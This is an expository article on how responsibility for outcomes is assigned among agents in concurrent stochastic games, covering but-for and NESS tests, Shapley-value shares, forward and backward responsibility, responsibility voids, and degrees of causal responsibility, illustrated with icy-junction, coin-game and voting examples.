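# Assigning responsibility to agents in concurrent stochastic games

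## Games in which several agents act at once and chance intervenes

Responsibility attribution is the problem of deciding which of several agents should answer for an outcome they produced together, and to what degree. Philosophers and lawyers have long studied it for people, and computer scientists now also study it for groups of robots, vehicles and software agents. It is hardest when the agents choose at the same moment, so that none can react to the others, and when luck also affects the result. Researchers usually model such situations as concurrent stochastic games, and they have proposed several conflicting definitions of responsibility for these games.

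*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives a small example that contains most of the difficulty. Two autonomous cars approach a snowy junction without signals, car 1 heading west and car 2 heading north. Each car either brakes or keeps going. Each wants to save time, but a crash would be far worse than a delay. Because the road is slippery, a car that brakes may still fail to stop, with probability 0.2 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2. The cars crash if neither stops.

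Suppose car 1 brakes with probability $x_1$ and car 2 with probability $x_2$. Car 1 stops only if it brakes and the brakes hold, which happens with probability $0.8x_1$, so it fails to stop with probability $1 - 0.8x_1$. For car 2 the same reasoning gives $1 - 0.4x_2$. The cars choose independently and slide independently, so the two probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{crash}) = (1 - 0.8x_1)(1 - 0.4x_2)$$

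If neither car brakes, a crash is certain. The probability of a crash is 0.6 if only car 2 brakes, 0.2 if only car 1 brakes, and still 0.12 if both brake.

The effect of one car's braking depends on what the other car does. When car 2 keeps going, braking by car 1 cuts the crash probability by 0.8. When car 2 brakes, braking by car 1 cuts it by only 0.48, because car 2 has already removed some of the danger. Since the effect of car 1's braking can't be given as a single number, any way of dividing responsibility for a crash needs to be justified as well as calculated.

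### The game model

A concurrent stochastic game has five ingredients:

- a finite set of agents, here the two cars;
- a finite set of states, here the approach to the junction, a crash, and a safe passage;
- for each agent in each state, a set of available actions, here "brake" and "keep going";
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and every joint action (one action per agent);
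- labels, which mark the states where some basic fact holds, such as "crash".

For the junction, the transition probabilities out of the starting state fit in a small table. The crash and safe states each lead only back to themselves.

| Car 1 | Car 2 | Probability of crash | Probability of safe passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| brakes | brakes | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| brakes | keeps going | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| keeps going | brakes | 0.6 | 0.4 |
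| keeps going | keeps going | 1 | 0 |

Most games of interest last longer than one step. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, describe two users who share a wireless channel, each with enough energy for one transmission. In each step a user transmits or waits. If both transmit at once, the signals interfere and get through only with probability $q$; if one waits for the other, both messages arrive for certain. The states record who has transmitted and who still has energy. Simultaneity matters because in a turn-based game, where exactly one player moves in each state, the second user would see the first transmit and could wait.

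A play is one run of the game, a sequence of states and joint actions in which every step has positive probability. A strategy specifies how an agent acts, possibly at random, and in general may depend on everything that has happened so far. Mu and Najib consider only memoryless strategies, in which the probability of each action depends only on the current state. This makes the mathematics much easier, but it is a drawback when an outcome has a deadline, since the best action may depend on how many steps remain and a memoryless agent cannot count them. Mu and Najib acknowledge this and leave agents with memory to future work.

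A strategy profile contains one strategy for each agent. At the junction a profile is just the pair $(x_1, x_2)$. Once the profile is fixed, every play has a definite probability. At each step, multiply the probabilities with which the agents choose their actions, then multiply by the probability of the transition that follows; the product over all steps is the probability of the play. (Mu and Najib's printed formula leaves out the transition probability, but their numbers for the junction require it, and the definition that Kwiatkowska and colleagues give includes it.) The play in which car 1 brakes and slides while car 2 keeps going, for instance, has probability $x_1(1-x_2)\cdot 0.2$. Adding up the four plays that end in a crash gives

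$$0.12x_1x_2 + 0.2x_1(1-x_2) + 0.6(1-x_1)x_2 + (1-x_1)(1-x_2),$$

which simplifies to $1 - 0.8x_1 - 0.4x_2 + 0.32x_1x_2$, the crash formula multiplied out. Mu, Najib and Oren (2025), in *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, build their whole analysis on this idea: they treat the action probabilities as unknowns, so that the probability of an outcome becomes a polynomial in them.

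Fixing every agent's strategy turns the game into a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with known probabilities. Fixing only some of the strategies leaves a decision problem for the other agents. If those agents act as one, the problem is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker facing chance. For example, if car 1 brakes half the time, the crash probability is $0.6(1-0.4x_2)$, which car 2 can reduce to a minimum of 0.36 by always braking. Standard algorithms solve such problems efficiently even for large models. Several definitions of responsibility rely on these algorithms, because working out what would have happened if the others had done their best means solving a problem of this kind.

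### Outcomes and guarantees

Assigning responsibility for an outcome requires defining that outcome precisely. Researchers in this field write outcomes in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a play unfolds. "Crash in the next step" is $\bigcirc\,\text{crash}$, and "crash within two steps" is $\Diamond_{\le 2}\,\text{crash}$. Both are special cases or close relatives of the bounded "until" formula $\phi\,\mathbf{U}_{\le k}\,\phi'$, which is true of a play if $\phi'$ holds in some state no later than step $k$ and $\phi$ holds in every state before that state. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use $\neg\text{crash}\;\mathbf{U}_{\le 10}\;\text{goal}$ for a robot on a grid that has to reach its goal within ten steps without crashing on the way.

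The time bound can change both how likely an outcome is and which agents can prevent it. In a game where cars meet at one junction after another, for example, a crash is more likely within ten steps than within two. At the single junction, nothing changes after the first step, so both bounds give the same probability.

The next ingredient is a way to say what a group of agents can bring about. Probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic, or PATL, does this with a formula such as

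$$\langle C \rangle\, \mathbf{P}_{\le p}[\psi].$$

It means that the coalition $C$ has strategies that keep the probability of $\psi$ at or below $p$, whatever strategies the agents outside $C$ use. The coalition commits to its strategies first, and they must work against every possible response.

At the junction, $\langle\{1\}\rangle \mathbf{P}_{\le 0.2}[\bigcirc\,\text{crash}]$ is true because car 1 can brake with probability 1. The crash probability is then $0.2(1-0.4x_2)$, which never exceeds 0.2. Car 2 alone cannot guarantee a crash probability below 0.6, which is the value when it brakes and car 1 keeps going. Together the cars can guarantee 0.12. In their 2025 paper, Mu, Najib and Oren write the coalition formula without the clause about the other agents' strategies, which it needs to express a guarantee. Mu and Najib include the clause in their 2026 paper.

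Software can check such formulas automatically. For turn-based games, Šimaitis (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, presented a version of the logic that also handles rewards, along with a tool called PRISM-games. Kwiatkowska and colleagues later extended the tool to concurrent games. Neither work is about responsibility, but if responsibility is defined in terms of what agents can guarantee, these algorithms apply with little extra work.

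### The but-for test and the NESS test

A guarantee concerns what agents could do, but many accounts of responsibility also consider whether an agent's actions made a difference. For this they borrow the but-for test from the law, under which a defendant's act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, gives the formal version, counterfactual dependence. An effect depends on an event if both occurred and there is some alternative to the event under which the effect would not have occurred.

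The result of the test depends on that alternative. Suppose someone destroys a ship's life preserver and a sailor drowns for want of one. Without that act, the preserver might still be on its hook, or heavy seas might have destroyed it anyway, and the test gives different answers in the two cases. A definition's counterfactual baseline is what it assumes the agents did instead. A game narrows the possibilities by listing every action each agent had, but we must still choose whether to hold the other agents to what they actually did or let them respond as well as they can.

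When chance is involved, we must also choose whether to keep random outcomes fixed when asking what would have happened otherwise. Suppose car 1 kept going, car 2 braked and slid, and they crashed. If car 1 had braked and we keep car 2's slide fixed, the probability of a crash is 0.2, the chance that car 1 would have slid too. If we instead redraw at random whether each car slides, the probability is 0.12. With either probability, we still cannot say whether they would have crashed. Courts face a similar problem when they cannot prove what would have happened, and some in effect ask instead whether the act was necessary for the harm to have been as likely as it was. Car 1's decision meets this test because, given that car 2 braked, it raised the chance of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6.

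A more famous weakness of the but-for test appears when two fires, each large enough to burn down a house, merge and burn it down. The house would still have burned down if only one of them had been present, so neither fire passes the test, which absurdly implies that nothing caused the damage. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", to handle such cases. As Wright (2001) roughly states it in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, a condition contributed to a result if and only if it was necessary for the sufficiency of some set of conditions that actually existed and was sufficient for the result. Each fire passes this test. For example, a set containing the first fire, oxygen, fuel along its path, a house still standing and so on, but not the second fire, is sufficient to destroy the house, and it would not be sufficient without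 the first fire.

Wright also discusses a pollution case from 1904, *Warren v. Parkhurst*, in which twenty-six mill owners each discharged a trivial amount of sewage into a creek. No single discharge was necessary or sufficient for the stench. Suppose (the figure is invented) that any twenty discharges would have ruined the plaintiff's property, but nineteen would not. Any mill together with nineteen others then forms a sufficient set that is no longer sufficient without that mill, so the NESS test counts every mill as a contributor. When only one sufficient set exists, the NESS test gives the same answers as the but-for test.

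The word "actually" matters when one potential cause takes effect before another can. If the first fire burns the house down before the second arrives, only the first is a cause, because any set built around the second lacks a required element, a house that is still standing.

Mu and Najib adapt the NESS test to games by replacing conditions with strategies. Agent $i$ bears responsibility for an outcome under a strategy profile if there is a coalition $J$, not containing $i$, whose strategies allow some play in which the outcome does not happen, but guarantee the outcome when combined with $i$'s strategy. If neither car ever brakes, both cars meet this condition. Car 1's strategy alone does not guarantee a crash, because car 2 could still brake and stop, but the two cars' strategies together do. The same holds with the cars swapped.

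If each car instead brakes one time in a hundred, the crash probability is $0.992 \times 0.996$, or about 98.8 percent. No coalition's strategies guarantee a crash any more, because there is a small chance that a car brakes and stops, so nobody is responsible under this test. A responsibility void occurs when the outcome happens but no agent is responsible under a given definition. Here, a change of one percentage point in behaviour creates one. A yes-or-no test based on sufficiency is too sensitive to small changes in behaviour for games with chance. Mu and Najib use it as a starting point and then turn to a graded measure of how much an agent's strategy raises the probability of the outcome.

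### The Shapley value

A graded measure needs a rule for dividing a joint effect, and most of the work in this area takes its rule from cooperative game theory. Start with a value function $v$, which assigns a number to every coalition. Imagine the agents joining one at a time, in some order, and credit each agent with the amount by which $v$ changes when it joins. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the average of that credit over all possible orders. For agent $i$ among $n$ agents,

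$$\phi_i = \sum_{J \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|J|!\,(n-|J|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(J\cup\{i\}) - v(J)\bigr),$$

where $N$ is the set of all agents. The fraction looks forbidding but is only a count: it is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $J$ come before $i$.

Two agents can be added in two orders. Suppose two lorries grit icy roads. Lorry A alone covers 20 km in a night and lorry B alone 30 km, but their routes overlap, so together they cover only 40 km. If A goes first, A adds 20 km and B adds the remaining 20. If B goes first, B adds 30 km and A adds 10. The averages are 15 km for A and 25 km for B, which sum to 40.

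Four properties, or axioms, single out this rule, and no other rule has all of them:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between the value of the full group and the value of the empty coalition, so nothing is left over.
- Symmetry: two agents that contribute equally to every coalition get equal shares.
- Null player: an agent that never changes the value of any coalition gets zero.
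- Additivity: if you add two value functions, each agent's shares add up too.

The last of these is about adding value functions. It does not imply that responsibility for "this or that" equals responsibility for this plus responsibility for that. Mu and Najib give the example of the outcome "crash or no crash". It happens whatever anyone does, so nobody bears any responsibility for it, though somebody may well bear some for "crash" and for "no crash" taken separately.

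The axioms also leave open the most important decision, which is what $v$ should measure. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) build $v$ from yes-or-no verdicts on whether a coalition is responsible. They chose the Shapley value over other indices because it is familiar and canonical. That is a reasonable ground for a convention, but it doesn't show that responsibility must obey the axioms. Mu and Najib instead let $v$ be a probability, and when neither car brakes, their measure gives the larger share to car 1, whose brakes work better. Two definitions can therefore use the Shapley value and satisfy all four axioms, yet divide responsibility for the same crash differently.

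### When responsibility is assigned, and what kind it is

Baier and colleagues distinguish two points in time at which responsibility can be assessed. Forward responsibility is assessed over the whole game before anyone has moved, and concerns who has the power to prevent the outcome. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, a 2021 survey, calls this an ex ante viewpoint and contrasts it with backward responsibility, which concerns who is accountable for what happened.

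Responsibility judged in advance can differ from responsibility judged afterwards, even in a small game. Two players each pick heads or tails without seeing the other's choice, and the bad outcome is a mismatch. Neither player alone can rule out a mismatch in advance, so only the pair has forward responsibility. If one then picks heads and the other tails, each could have prevented the mismatch by switching, given the other's choice. Baier and colleagues say that both caused the result in this sense, though neither was in a position to know it.

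Backward definitions also differ in what they assess. Baier and colleagues assign responsibility for a given play that ended badly, while Mu and Najib assign it for a strategy profile. If both cars brake half the time, they crash with probability $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$, but a measure that depends only on the profile gives the same result whether or not a particular run ends in a crash. Such a measure suits someone assessing how the cars were programmed, but it suits an accident investigator less well, because the investigator will want to know whether car 1 actually braked.

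This work concerns causal and strategic responsibility, meaning who made a difference to the outcome and who could have. Baier and colleagues begin from an everyday conception of moral responsibility, which requires that the person can plan and act intentionally, that their actions are causally linked to the outcome, and that they could have acted otherwise. But they leave out values and intent, and so avoid the word "blameworthiness". Mu and Najib also do not try to formalise moral responsibility, which they consider extremely complex and without consensus, though they hope their work can contribute to it.

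Wright separates the empirical question of whether conduct contributed to an injury from the normative question of how far the law should hold someone responsible for it. A man stabs a woman, who refuses treatment on religious grounds and dies. The stabbing easily passes the but-for test, but whether he legally caused her death is a further question, and theorists dispute whether policy or fact should settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for being legally responsible for it, in part because the law often holds people responsible for harm that others caused.

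The game model also lacks the legal distinction between actively causing a harm and failing to prevent it. Anglo-American law usually imposes no liability for merely failing to prevent a harm, except on people who had a special duty or created the danger. In the junction game, "keep going" is an action like any other, so failing to brake is equivalent to accelerating if the transition probabilities are the same.

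## Responsibility as the power to prevent an outcome

Under one family of definitions, an agent or group is responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented it, given what it knew at the time. These definitions usually start from the principle of alternative possibilities, which Harry Frankfurt discussed in 1969. Under this principle, people are morally responsible for an act only if they "could have done otherwise". Mohsen and Naumov (2026) point out in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* that many researchers take "could have done otherwise" to mean having a strategy that avoids the harm no matter what the other agents do.

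An advantage of this view is that it holds agents responsible only for outcomes they could have prevented. Because the strategy has to work against every choice the others might make, the test doesn't require guessing what they would have done. Failing to act counts just as much as acting. A designer can apply the test in advance to find out whether any agent could prevent a given failure. The view also fits a common intuition about ability. Mu and Najib imagine that car 2 at the icy junction had brakes that never failed. If both cars sometimes kept going, with equal probability, and they crashed, it would seem reasonable to hold car 2 more responsible, since it could have avoided the crash entirely.

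Researchers' formal definitions are stronger than this principle, however. "Only if" makes the ability to do otherwise a necessary condition, and Frankfurt himself constructed cases against even that. The definitions also treat the ability as sufficient once the harm has happened. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe a driver who brakes at a yellow light and is hit from behind by a lorry too heavy to stop in time. He could have avoided the collision by driving on, but the lorry driver could not have avoided it, so under these definitions only the driver who braked is responsible. This correctly identifies who could have prevented the collision, but it is a poor way to decide who should pay for it.

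### Forward and strategic backward responsibility

Baier and colleagues work with extensive-form games, which are trees of possible moves. At each branching point, either a player picks a branch or a chance player called Nature picks one at random with known probabilities. Each endpoint is labelled with whether the event $E$ happened. Points that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player has to act the same way at all of them. Information sets can also represent simultaneous choices, by having one player move first and the next move without seeing what the first did. A concurrent stochastic game with a deadline can therefore be written as a tree, though often a very large one.

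To find out what a coalition $C$ can do, Baier and colleagues merge its members into a single player who knows everything that any of them has seen or done. They then define two kinds of responsibility:

- $C$ is forward responsible for $E$ if it has a strategy under which $E$ never happens, whatever the other players and Nature do, and no smaller coalition within $C$ has one.
- $C$ is strategically backward responsible for $E$ on a play that ended in $E$ if, at some point on that play, it had a strategy that would have ruled out $E$ from then on, and again no smaller coalition within $C$ did. The strategy has to work from every point that $C$ could not tell apart from the actual one.

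Without the minimality condition, adding any bystander to a responsible group would produce another responsible group. The condition about information sets accounts for what agents don't know. In an example from Naumov and Tao's *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Alice holds a long and a short straw without showing which is which, and Bob draws one and loses. He would have won with the other straw, but it would be odd to hold him responsible for losing when he couldn't know which to draw. Naumov and Tao had argued in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) that, to be blameworthy, a coalition must have known that it had a preventing strategy and what that strategy was.

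### A coin game with three players

Baier and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a small game. Player 1 chooses between mode A and mode B. In mode A, players 2 and 3 each pick a side of a coin without seeing the other's choice. In mode B, Nature tosses a coin, and player 3 sees the result before picking a side. The event $E$ is a mismatch between the two sides.

No player can rule out a mismatch alone. Player 3 comes closest, but in mode A has to guess what player 2 picked. Players 1 and 3 can do it together if player 1 chooses mode B and player 3 copies the toss. Players 2 and 3 can also do it by agreeing on a side in mode A and having player 3 copy the toss in mode B. Players 1 and 2 can't, because player 3 could always pick the wrong side. The forward responsible coalitions are therefore $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$.

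To get individual shares, give a coalition the value 1 if it contains a responsible coalition and 0 otherwise, and take the Shapley value. Exactly one player in each joining order raises the value from 0 to 1:

| Order of joining | Player who raises the value to 1 |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 |

The forward shares are 1/6 for player 1, 1/6 for player 2 and 2/3 for player 3. Adapted to this setting, an older measure that Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2004 gives each player one divided by the size of the smallest responsible coalition they belong to. All three would get 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both coalitions.

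The backward shares depend on how the game went. If player 1 chose mode A and the other two mismatched, the same two coalitions are responsible and the shares stay at 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. If player 1 chose mode B, Nature tossed heads and player 3 picked tails, the shares become 0, 0 and 1, because player 3 could have prevented the mismatch alone and knew how. Baier and colleagues intend such shares only for comparing players within one play of one game, so the change from 2/3 to 1 does not measure how much worse player 3 behaved.

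### How the two notions fit together

The main theorem of Baier and colleagues connects the two definitions. A coalition is forward responsible for $E$ if and only if it contains a strategically backward responsible coalition on every play that ends in $E$, and no smaller coalition does. The groups with the power to prevent an outcome are therefore the smallest ones that would contain someone to hold responsible afterwards, however the outcome came about.

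If a coalition can prevent $E$ from the start, then it had a preventing strategy at the first move of every play that ends in $E$. Conversely, suppose a coalition contains a responsible group on every play that ends in $E$. Each of these plays then has a first point at which the coalition could have prevented $E$. The proof needs perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they saw or did. Perfect recall ensures that no play passes through two different information sets containing such points, so the preventing strategies from these points never conflict and the coalition can combine them into one strategy for the whole game.

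The theorem also requires the coalition to pool its information. Suppose player 1 hides a coin under one of two cups. Player 2 sees where it is and makes an irrelevant move, then player 3, who has seen nothing, picks a cup. $E$ is the event that player 3 picks the empty cup. Without pooling, players 2 and 3 would be backward responsible on every play where $E$ occurs, because once the coin is hidden, a plan to pick that cup would prevent $E$. Yet they would not be forward responsible, since no plan fixed in advance works for both cups. Pooling removes this mismatch by letting player 3's choice depend on what player 2 saw. The assumption is generous, since real agents may have had no way to tell each other what they saw.

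The theorem is also useful for checking examples, including one from the same paper. A car accident leaves three people needing first aid, and four bystanders arrive one after another. Each can save one victim, and $E$ is the event that at least one victim dies. Any three bystanders can guarantee that everyone survives, so each has a forward share of 1/4. When bystanders 1 and 3 help but 2 and 4 do not, only bystander 4 is strategically responsible, according to Baier and colleagues, because she knew she could save the last victim, whereas bystander 2 could still hope that others would help.

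But this can't be right if the theorem holds. Bystanders 1, 2 and 3 are forward responsible as a group, so that group must contain a responsible coalition on this play too. That coalition is bystanders 2 and 3, who could have saved the two remaining victims between them when bystander 2 arrived. If we count both responsible coalitions, bystander 4 gets 2/3 and bystanders 2 and 3 get 1/6 each, so bystander 3, who stopped to help, gets the same share as bystander 2, who didn't. The definition depends only on what a coalition could have done, so it cannot identify which member failed to help.

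### How hard the shares are to compute

To check whether a single coalition can surely prevent $E$, Baier and colleagues treat the coalition and everyone else as opponents in a two-player game. The coalition's payoff is $1$ if it avoids $E$ and $-1$ if it doesn't, so it can surely prevent $E$ exactly when its equilibrium payoff is $1$. Known algorithms find that payoff in polynomial time. To test whether the coalition is minimal, one removes the members one at a time and repeats the check.

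Individual shares are harder to compute because there are so many coalitions, about a million for twenty agents. Deciding whether an agent's share is positive is in NP, the class of problems for which a proposed proof of "yes" is quick to check. Here the proof is one responsible coalition that includes the agent. Computing the share is in #P, a class of counting problems, since it involves counting the coalitions that gain the power to prevent $E$ when the agent joins. Both results are upper bounds, and Baier and colleagues do not show that either problem is among the hardest in its class.

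"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of the whole tree. A game with a short description can have an enormous tree, and working from the short description can be much harder. Jiang and Naumov studied decisions in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and a logical formula specifies which results are acceptable. In this setting, deciding whether some single agent is responsible for every unacceptable result is complete for the class $\Pi_3$, which computer scientists believe is well beyond NP.

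### When nobody is responsible

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) count responsibility voids among the difficulties that institutional rules create for assigning moral responsibility. In the theory of Baier and colleagues, every agent's share of responsibility is zero in only two cases. In the trivial case, $E$ could never have happened. In the other, even all the agents acting together could not have ruled out $E$, because it might still have happened by chance. The icy junction is an example of the second case, since both cars can brake and still slide.

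Without chance, a void can arise only if every play ends in $E$, since otherwise the agents could have followed a play that avoids it. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) includes an axiom against voids that is similarly limited to cases without uncertainty. With chance, if there is even a one-in-a-billion risk of $E$ that nobody can remove, no one is forward responsible under the theory, however recklessly they behave.

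Voids are much more common when responsibility must fall on a single agent. Mohsen and Naumov describe three factories, each of which has to dump a load of pollutant into one of two lakes. Factory 1 can use lake A or B, factory 2 lake B or C, and factory 3 lake A or C. Two loads kill the fish in a lake. If the factories choose simultaneously, none can guarantee that all the fish survive, because the other two might pick the same lake. So no factory is ever individually responsible. Under the definition of Baier and colleagues, the three factories together are responsible, with a share of 1/3 each.

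Letting the factories choose in turn doesn't always prevent a responsibility void. If factory 1 picks lake A and factory 2 picks lake B, factory 3 can save the fish by picking lake C and is responsible if it doesn't. But if factory 2 picks lake C instead, some fish will die whatever factory 3 does. No single factory had a strategy that was sure to save them, so no factory is responsible. Putting factories 2 and 3 under one company closes the void, because that company can always adapt to factory 1's choice. Naumov and Tao proved in 2025 that closing every void requires a strong concentration of power. If the decision is yes or no and everyone knows what has happened so far, every possible result has an individual responsible for it only if, on every path, a single agent can at some point force either a yes or a no.

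Sharing responsibility within coalitions avoids this conclusion but also has odd results. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board refuses, so the case never reaches the governor, and an innocent prisoner is executed. Jiang and Naumov note that neither party is individually responsible, because neither could have guaranteed clemency, even though the board's refusal made the execution certain. Under Baier and colleagues' definition, the board and the governor are jointly responsible and each bears half the responsibility, although the governor had no decision to make.

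It is also debatable whether having several responsible agents is good. Jiang and Naumov treat it as a flaw, since each agent may leave the problem to the others or blame them afterwards. Mohsen and Naumov want at least $k$ agents to be individually responsible for every harmful outcome, so that they can catch each other's mistakes. They prove that if any way of dividing control achieves this, some division among just $k$ agents does too.

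### Simultaneous moves and private information

The theory of Baier and colleagues built on *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019), which works directly with concurrent games. These games have no chance moves, and their agents have no memory. A coalition can agree on a plan, but each member has to act only on its own information. The coalition is backward responsible for an outcome if, in some state on the actual history, it had such a plan for avoiding the outcome and no smaller coalition within it did.

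In their main example, four leaders visit a king. N and E carry pills containing 1 and 3 grams of poison, while W and S carry pills containing 3 and 5 grams of an antidote that is itself poisonous. A gram of one neutralises a gram of the other, and a surplus of 4 grams of either kills. N and E have access to the king's cup first, then W and S, and nobody sees what the others do. All four drop in their pills, so the cup ends up with 4 grams of poison and 8 of antidote, and the king dies.

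Four minimal coalitions could have prevented this. N and S could both have held back, which would have left at most 3 grams of either substance, and E and S could have done the same. W and S could have added W's pill but not S's, leaving a surplus of at most 3 grams whatever N and E did. N, E and W could have added only E's pill, which is safe with or without S's. The Shapley value gives S a share of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. Yazdanpanah and colleagues comment that leaders with more poison have larger shares, but N, with 1 gram, has the same share as E, with 3. An agent's share depends on which coalitions it can complete, which is only loosely related to how much it carries. Given what everyone else did, either W or S alone could have saved the king by holding back, so each would count as having causal backward responsibility for his death, but neither could have known this.

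On this view, the actual sequence of events can matter little, as a puzzle about a traveller in the desert shows. One enemy poisons the water in his canteen, another later empties it, and he dies of thirst. Neither enemy alone could have guaranteed his survival, so each gets a 1/2 share of the responsibility, even though he never drank the poison.

One of the paper's formal claims is incorrect. Yazdanpanah and colleagues state that if some coalition is responsible for murder and some coalition is responsible for robbery, an agent's share for "murder or robbery" equals its share for murder plus its share for robbery. But they also prove that all agents' shares for an outcome add up to 1 whenever some coalition is responsible for it. The shares for "murder or robbery" would then add up to 2, which is impossible.

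Baier and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that the preventing plan has to work only from the actual state, even if the agents could not tell that state from others. Suppose one player secretly picks heads and another then picks tails without having seen the first choice. The second player is responsible for the mismatch, because picking heads would have prevented it from the actual state, but the first player isn't, though neither knew what the other would pick. This asymmetry disappears if both players choose simultaneously, but it arises whenever one hidden move follows another, as with the king's cup.

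Checking responsibility is also harder here. It is $\Delta_2^P$-complete, which roughly means that it takes a polynomial number of steps, some of which may require solving an NP problem. The check of Baier and colleagues runs in polynomial time partly because its input is a tree of every possible play, which can be far larger than the graph of states used here.

### Responsibility for running a risk

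If chance can always intervene, certain avoidance is too strict a standard. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2023), in *Group Responsibility for Exceeding Risk Threshold*, replace it with a limit on probability. Each state of their model comes with a probability for the bad event, whether or not the event actually happens there. A group is responsible for exceeding an acceptable risk $\alpha$ if

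- the probability of the bad event in the current state is above $\alpha$;
- one step earlier, the group had a strategy that would have kept the probability at or below $\alpha$, whatever the others did;
- no smaller group within it had such a strategy.

Gladyshev and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has been drinking at a party and can drive home or take a taxi. The (invented) probability of an accident is 0.05 if she drives and 0.01 if she takes the taxi, and the acceptable risk is 0.02. She is responsible for exceeding the acceptable risk if she drives, even if she gets home safely, but not if she takes the taxi, even if it crashes. They compare this with endangerment offences such as drink-driving, where the law punishes people for creating a danger whether or not anyone gets hurt.

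Whether Alice is responsible for driving depends heavily on the threshold for acceptable risk. With a threshold of 0.06, she would not be responsible, because the risk of driving is within it. With a threshold of 0.005, she would not be responsible either, because even the taxi is too risky and she had no way to comply. A stricter safety standard can therefore remove an agent's responsibility.

With several agents, the threshold also affects who is responsible. Suppose two chemical plants can each store a dangerous substance near a reservoir, and the yearly risk of contamination is 0.01 if neither does, 0.04 if one does and 0.10 if both do (these figures are also invented). Both plants store it. If the acceptable risk is 0.05, each plant is individually responsible, because either could have kept the risk at 0.04 by not storing the substance. If the acceptable risk is 0.03, the plants are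 responsible as a pair, because only together could they have met the limit. With that lower limit, the pair would still be responsible if only one plant had stored the substance, including the plant that did not store it, because the risk would be 0.04.

Gladyshev and colleagues show that an algorithm can check their definition in polynomial time. They do not divide responsibility into shares, and assume that every agent knows the current state. They also look back only one step, so if a mechanic disables a car's brakes and the driver sets off some time later, the definition does not take the mechanic's decision into account.

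## Responsibility as having caused the outcome

Suppose eleven people vote in secret between candidates A and B, and A loses by four votes to seven. Any six voters could have guaranteed a win for A, but no five could. Strategic backward responsibility depends only on what groups of voters could have guaranteed, so Baier and colleagues give all eleven voters an equal share of 1/11 in A's defeat, including the four who voted for A. Causal definitions avoid this result by starting from what the agents actually did. Under these definitions, an agent is responsible if its actions made a difference to the outcome, whether or not it knew so at the time.

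In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) use the example of a doctor to defend leaving knowledge out of the definition of responsibility. The doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies as a result. Because the treatment caused the death, the doctor may well bear full responsibility for it in the causal sense, but whether he is to blame depends on what he knew or should have known. An inquiry can therefore establish what went wrong before it considers what anyone knew.

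The drawback is that causal responsibility isn't a moral judgment. Chockler and Halpern say there is no question that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But judging his decision morally also requires considering what else he could have done and what would have followed.

### Structural causal models and actual causes

Most of this work describes the world with a structural causal model, which is a list of variables and equations. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and each of the others has an equation that computes its value from the rest. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, we replace its equation with the new value, leave the other equations alone and recompute. This replacement is called an intervention.

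In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's stone gets there first. Chockler and Halpern use five yes-or-no variables: whether each of them throws, whether each stone hits, and whether the bottle breaks. Suzy's stone hits if she throws it, and Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's has not hit. The bottle breaks if either stone hits. If we intervene so that Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's stone hits and the bottle still breaks, so her throw fails the but-for test.

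Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with such cases by applying the but-for test while holding some other facts in place. In Halpern's 2015 version of their definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if

- both the event and the outcome happened;
- there are some other variables such that, if we hold them at their actual values and change the event, the outcome no longer happens;
- no smaller part of the event meets the second condition.

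Suzy's throw passes the test because the bottle survives if we remove her throw and hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone did not hit it. Billy's throw fails because Suzy's stone still breaks the bottle without it, whatever other facts we hold fixed.

The answer depends on which variables the modeller includes. If we leave out the two variables for the stones' hits, the model doesn't distinguish Suzy from Billy. Chockler and Halpern show that both throws then count as causes.

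### How far an agent was from being decisive

Chockler and Halpern turn this yes-or-no notion into a number. They use Halpern and Pearl's original definition of 2001, which also lets us give the other variables values they did not actually have, subject to some safeguards. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0.

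If B wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote decides the election, so each voter has degree 1/6. If B wins 7–4, one switch is enough, so each of the seven winning voters has degree 1/2. At 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive, so each winning voter has degree 1. The losing voters have degree 0 for B's victory, the result that the strategic shares fail to give.

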